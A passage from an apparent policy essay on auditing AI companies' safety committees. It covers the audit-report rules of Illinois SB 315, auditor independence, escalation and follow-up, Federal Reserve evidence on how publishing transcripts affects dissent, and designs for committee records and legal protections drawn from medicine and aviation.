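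Readers can't tell from the summary's best-known conclusion, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", whether the accusations were true. A board could reach that conclusion after finding them all false, or after finding some true but not serious enough to require removing him. Readers would know which if the summary had graded each accusation.

Briefing a board orally makes legal sense, because opponents in a lawsuit may demand a written report. But directors who join later then have to rely on what their colleagues remember. Writing up the facts separately from the legal advice would avoid this.

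### What an Illinois audit report must contain

The law that the Illinois General Assembly passed, SB 315, makes a written report compulsory for large developers from 2028. The outside auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main safety section;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations;
- the assessment of internal controls;
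- the auditors' names, their conflicts of interest and how the firm manages these;
- the methods and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

The list does not require the auditor to judge whether a release was wise, grade the evidence or report refused access. Grades and refusals would fit naturally under the item on methods. The same section of the law bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor also has grounds to compare the published reasons for a release with the committee's papers.

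The auditor gives the report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management and homeland security agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, and can remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

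The law entitles the officials only to a redacted version of the report, even if they ask for it. But it also exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected them to obtain some. The developer has to keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The law doesn't mention a right for the auditor to dispute redactions publicly, so the auditor should put that right in the contract.

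### The auditor's own incentives

An auditor can soften a report without being asked, because the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. The Illinois law bars fees that depend on the result but leaves that choice with the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, public disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies. At AAL-3 and above, they want someone other than the company to pay for the audit. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing, but these proposals would also restrict their employers.

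METR has dealt with the problem of fees by relying on donations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It takes no payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it model access and free usage.

The need for continued access can influence even an auditor who takes no fee. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design and led it to set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. In some cases, it refrained from making an unflattering claim. METR still sent companies the draft a week before publication for notice, not approval, and made only minor changes in response.

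Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, for example by holding none of its shares and taking no funding from it. Zvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign, but readers of Goodfire's findings should know about the offer.

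An audit report should disclose who paid for the audit, what free access the auditor received, any talks about future work, and any job offers or previous employment. A reviewer outside the audit team can compare the first draft with the published version and ask about every criticism that was removed.

### Escalation and follow-up

Some findings can't wait for the report. If the auditor discovers that the monitoring a panel relied on is switched off, the auditor should tell the responsible executive in writing that day and set a deadline for a reply. If the reply is inadequate, the auditor goes to the board or its safety committee, leaving out any director whose own conduct is in question. The auditor goes to a regulator next, or first if people are in immediate danger. The auditor's confidentiality agreement has to permit these disclosures.

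A dated letter also makes it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know. In Illinois, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, and within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A skipped review would not count as such an incident, but harm that resulted from it might.

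The full, unredacted report should go to the board as well as to the executives, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Executives should first have a chance to correct factual errors. The auditor should give the board a list of the changes they requested, so that directors can see whether the executives corrected a date or tried to remove a criticism.

A company can accept every recommendation and change very little. Suppose the auditor recommends that panel members get their papers two working days before a meeting, and the company adds this to its policy. The auditor should then check the delivery times for the next five decisions. If the papers arrived on time for only three, the company has only partly carried out the recommendation, even though it changed its policy. If the company rejects a recommendation, the follow-up report should record why and who accepted the risk.

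Repeated reviews help readers see which earlier criticisms a company has dealt with. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. METR reviewed the same section of the August report in November, so readers can compare the two reviews.

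The annual audits in Illinois could work the same way, but the law doesn't require developers to carry out the recommendations or the next auditor to check whether they did. The contract should therefore include a return visit, perhaps six months after the report, with the same access to records and staff.

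## Keeping records that can be audited without silencing debate

An auditor needs good records, but members may object less if they know somebody will read their words. In 1993, Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress that publishing his committee's discussions would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed began publishing them anyway, and economists later found that members voiced less disagreement but also came to meetings better prepared.

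### The transcripts nobody knew about

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, has 19 seats, for seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, when the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the archives held typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish those of future meetings too, with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore read what members said before and after they began to expect publication.

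The transcripts show that votes can greatly understate disagreement. In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) found a formal dissent rate of 7.5%, but a disagreement rate of about 30% when members discussed interest rates. She cites a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40% in private conference votes and 9% in official decisions.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, analyzed coded records of what each member said at 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. Members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals once they knew about the transcripts. An earlier version, Meade and Stasavage (2004), reported the same for the committee's "bias", its signal about future policy. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, give counts from the same data, excluding 1993. Each period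 in this table has 32 meetings.

| Voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Voiced dissents | 48 (15%) | 27 (8%) |
| Voiced dissents by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Formal votes against the chair | 35 (11%) | 13 (4%) |
| Voiced dissent, then voted with the chair | 27 | 16 |

Swank and colleagues found no sign that the later decisions were easier. The Fed changed its main interest rate ten times in the later period, compared with five in the earlier one.

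The real debate may have moved elsewhere. Laurence Meyer, a Federal Reserve governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled that the governors met the day before meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee and had "a much truer give-and-take" there. The regional bank presidents did not attend. His account fits the sharp fall in the governors' dissents, but he joined after the Fed agreed in 1993 to publish its transcripts, so it can't show that publication caused these earlier meetings.

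### More preparation and more conformity

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for benefits of transparency as well as costs. They used an algorithm that sorts words into topics and estimates how much of each person's speech concerns each topic. They also separated the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, from the discussion of policy, where members react to the chair's proposal.

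They compared newcomers with veterans to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of changes in the economy. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more. The last column of the table gives the extra change for a newcomer compared with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed. All the changes are percentages of the average before November 1993.

| | Average member | Extra change for newcomers |
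|---|---|---|
| Economy: numbers quoted | +53% | +48% |
| Policy: words spoken | +30% | No clear difference |
| Policy: separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Policy: questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Policy: numbers quoted | +45% | +78% |

Newcomers also covered a wider range of topics when discussing the economy, which suggests they had prepared more. When discussing policy, they covered fewer topics and sounded more like their colleagues. The algorithm's estimate of their chance of not dissenting rose by 3.5% relative to veterans. This last result is fragile, because the difference was not statistically significant when Hansen and colleagues used the hand-coded dissents instead.

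Hansen and colleagues compared the gain from preparation with the loss from conformity by measuring how well each member's topics predicted what others discussed later. By this measure, newcomers became more influential with other members, including Greenspan, so the researchers concluded that the gain was probably at least as large as the loss. But a colleague can take up a topic without learning anything from it, and the researchers don't claim that monetary policy improved.

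A newer paper, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), estimates whether the advice got better, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Publicity reduced disagreement with the chair by about 10 percentage points among governors and 4 among regional presidents. Yet in the paper's statistical model, publicity made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, mainly because they held back their own policy biases to look competent and impartial. It made them less likely to recommend the right policy in booms. These results depend on the model's assumptions about which policy was right. Still, an auditor who sees fewer objections after a committee starts keeping transcripts can't conclude that its decisions have become worse.

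### Why a member with doubts keeps quiet

Economists attribute these effects to "career concerns", meaning that people act partly to impress whoever may hire or promote them. In 2005, Andrea Prat published a model of an expert working for an employer. As Swank and colleagues summarize it, the employer always gains from seeing the consequences of the expert's action, but can lose from seeing the action itself. If the action is visible, the expert may ignore private information and do what a competent person would be expected to do. The same logic applies to what people argue in a meeting.

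Suppose a safety committee member puts the chance that a release will go badly at 30%. Everyone else is in favor, so an objection won't change the decision. The member expects these effects on their reputation, in invented points:

- They object and the release goes well: −2, for raising a false alarm.
- They object and it goes badly: +3, for being right.
- They keep quiet and it goes badly: −1, because everyone was wrong together.
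- They keep quiet and it goes well: 0.

If outsiders will read the objection whatever happens, speaking has an expected value of (0.7 × −2) + (0.3 × 3) = −0.5 and silence has an expected value of 0.3 × −1 = −0.3, so the member keeps quiet. The result is different under other disclosure rules.

| What outsiders learn | Speaking | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome, but not who said what | −0.3 | −0.3 |
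| The outcome and the objection | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| The objection, but only a third of the failures | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| The objection, but only if the release goes badly | +0.9 | −0.3 |

If outsiders can't learn who objected, objecting and staying silent have the same effect on a committee member's reputation, so even a slight wish to warn colleagues is enough to make the member speak. Members have the most reason to stay silent when outsiders can see who objected but most failures stay hidden, because an objector who was right will still usually look wrong. A company that wants frank committees should therefore make its incidents public before it releases committee minutes.

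Under the last rule, a cautious member could object to every release in case one goes badly, because an objection does the member no harm if the release goes well. An auditor can check how often each member objects and whether the objections are specific.

### A laboratory test

Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested career concerns in an experiment. The details here come from an earlier draft (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016). They put 132 students in Zurich into groups of two committee members and one observer. The members voted on whether a hidden jar was blue or red, and the group's decision was blue unless both voted red. A quarter of the members knew the right color, and the rest had a clue that was right 55% of the time. The observer then guessed how likely each member was to be well informed, and the members' pay depended on that guess.

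The table shows how often committees chose the wrong color.

| | Everything secret | Votes public | Votes and discussion public |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 27% | 31% | 33% |
| When the default was right | 28% | 16% | 16% |
| When the default was wrong | 26% | 46% | 51% |

When the observer read along, 51% of members who claimed to be well informed were lying, compared with under 1% when deliberations were secret. Poorly informed members also stuck to their first answer more often, because changing it would have revealed how little they knew. Publishing only the votes did almost as much damage as publishing everything, although the theory had predicted none. Some well-informed members misled their partners, apparently to stand out.

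Publicity made these committees worse at leaving the default but better at keeping to it when it was right. If an AI model stays unreleased unless every member approves, the same pattern would mean fewer bad releases and more needless delays. If the launch goes ahead unless members agree to stop it, publicity could make them less likely to stop a bad launch. But the students had no stake in the jar's color, and most people on a safety committee presumably care whether the model is safe.

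### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

Like the FOMC, a safety committee is a small group of experts who meet repeatedly, care about their reputations and often defer to a powerful chair, but the two also differ in important ways.

The Fed restricts its officials' investments, while a safety committee member may own shares that gain value from a launch. A record of deliberations could restrain that self-interest, but an objection that becomes public could also cost the objector money.

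Anyone can follow inflation and unemployment after a rate decision, but a flaw in an AI model may be visible only to the company, and that is when the member in the example had most reason to keep quiet. The member's own managers may also be the first to read the minutes. Fed governors serve terms of up to 14 years, whereas OpenAI can dismiss its researchers, as it did in October.

FOMC members prepare for weeks and receive staff forecasts before each meeting. If a safety panel gets its papers only two hours in advance, keeping a transcript may make members conform more without making them prepare better, because they have no time to do so.

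An AI company can't promise committee members that transcripts of their meetings will stay private for five years, as the Fed normally can, because a court may order the company to hand them over within months.

Informal meetings are also easier to arrange at a company than at the FOMC. According to Hansen and colleagues, the FOMC tries to act consistently with a federal open-government law, which discourages the whole committee from meeting privately before its formal meetings. Nothing similar stops a company's executives from deciding on a release informally.

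### Five ways to keep the record

| Design | What it preserves | Whom it exposes | How people can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed minutes | Each member's position and reasons | Dissenters, to managers and courts | Decide before the meeting |
| Unattributed minutes | The arguments and the replies | A lone specialist whose argument gives them away | Soften an objection or merge it with a milder one |
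| Written votes before discussion | Each member's first view, with a date | Members whose first view proves wrong | Agree on the answers in advance, or write something vague |
| Sealed transcript, opened after a set time or an incident | The exact words | Everyone, but later | Talk elsewhere, or define "incident" narrowly |
| Dissent that only an outside auditor reads | Objections that members won't make aloud | The dissenter, to the auditor and possibly a court | Ignore it, since the committee never has to reply |

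Written votes take little time. Each member sends the secretary a probability of serious harm and their main concern before hearing anyone else's view. This prevents members from simply copying the chair and gives a later auditor an estimate that hindsight can't change. Members need to know that they may change their minds, or they will defend their first answer.

A sealed transcript needs a custodian outside the company, so that nobody can edit or delete it. The company should also decide in advance when the transcript will be opened. One option is to open it after any incident the company has to report to a state. It should also be opened after a set period, because some failures never become incidents. Five years would be too long for AI, since the company may have replaced the model several times by then. One or two years would leave time to correct the process.

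Private dissent works only if an auditor is available to receive it on the day of the decision. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous embedded assessments, which would provide one. The main weakness of private dissent is that an objection the committee never hears can't improve its decision. With the member's permission, the auditor could raise the concern with the committee before it votes, without naming the member, though in a panel of five, colleagues may still guess who it was.

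Companies don't have to choose a single design. At the Bank of England, members of the rate-setting committee debate freely on the first day and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015, the bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues see little harm in this, because members have done their thinking before the second day starts. A safety committee could do something similar in one afternoon:

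1. Members submit written votes.
2. They discuss the release freely, while the secretary lists each argument and the reply to it without names.
3. Each member casts a final vote under their own name, with a paragraph of reasons.
4. Anyone with a remaining concern can send it to the outside auditor.

The final votes would still reveal dissenters to their managers, so the company should limit who can read the votes. There would be no verbatim record of the free discussion, and an auditor would have to work without one.

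None of these designs stops members from deciding beforehand, but the written votes help to detect it. If five members make ten decisions and none of the 50 first votes differs from the final vote, every case may have been easy. But if the first votes also use the same phrases, or the launch announcement predates them, the auditor should ask who talked to whom that week. The committee could require members to log, in one line, the date, people and subject of any earlier conversation about a pending release. A stricter rule might discourage useful conversations, such as an engineer explaining a test to a member who didn't understand it.

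### Protected channels in medicine and aviation

A company's promise to keep dissent confidential doesn't bind a court, and legal privilege covers little of what a safety committee says. In medicine and aviation, Congress has protected some safety information by law. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects "patient safety work product", which includes reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organization, an outside body that collects such reports and looks for patterns. A separate law restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtains after a crash.

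| | Patient safety work product | Cockpit voice recordings |
|---|---|---|
| What the law protects | Reports to the patient safety organization and the analysis of them | The audio, and any part of the transcript that the NTSB has not published |
| What stays available | Medical records, bills and other original records | The parts of the transcript that the NTSB considers relevant to the accident |
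| When a court can order disclosure | Rarely, for example if a judge reads it privately and finds material evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere | If a judge reviews it privately and finds that a party can't get a fair trial without it |
| Protection for individuals | Employers may not punish staff for reporting in good faith | The aviation regulator does not use the recording to fine pilots or take away their licenses |

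The medical reporting law aims to encourage staff to write reports that might not otherwise exist. Pilots have no choice about being recorded, so the cockpit recorder law limits what others can do with the recordings. A private note to an auditor resembles the medical report, and a sealed committee transcript resembles the cockpit recording.

Legal protection for a record is useless if nobody saves the record. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. The voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and it recorded over the event before anyone switched it off. Congress responded that year by requiring a move to 25-hour recorders. Similarly, a company that deletes committee recordings once the minutes are final may no longer have them when it discovers that a release has gone wrong.

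### Does protection hide negligence?

Critics object that these protections can conceal negligence from the people it harmed. A hospital may conclude in its own analysis that it had too few nurses on duty the night a patient died, and the family's lawyer may never see that analysis. Hospitals also have an incentive to label as many records as possible as protected. In 2004, Florida voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of adverse medical incidents. A hospital argued that the federal law shielded some of its incident reports, but in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the protection does not cover records that state law requires a hospital to keep.

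Defenders of protection reply that the family loses little, because the hospital might never have written the analysis without protection, and the family can still get the medical records and question the nurses under oath. This is persuasive if people would otherwise keep quiet, but the Fed's experience suggests that many would still speak. Voiced dissent there fell by almost half after members learned of the transcripts, but the rest continued. A broad protection for AI committees would therefore hide many objections that members would have made anyway.

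Protecting warnings raises a particular difficulty in AI cases, where an injured person may most need to prove that executives knew of a danger. The best evidence of that is often the warning itself. If the law protected every warning, an executive could ignore one and keep it out of court.

A narrower law could avoid this by protecting only what a member tells an outside auditor and what people say in a review after an incident. Courts could still obtain test results, approvals, access logs, any record the company's safety framework requires, and any warning sent to someone with the power to stop the release. A judge could read the protected material privately and disclose it if it contained evidence of a crime, or if a party couldn't get a fair trial without it. Members would have to be told about these exceptions before they wrote anything, and some would still decide to say nothing.
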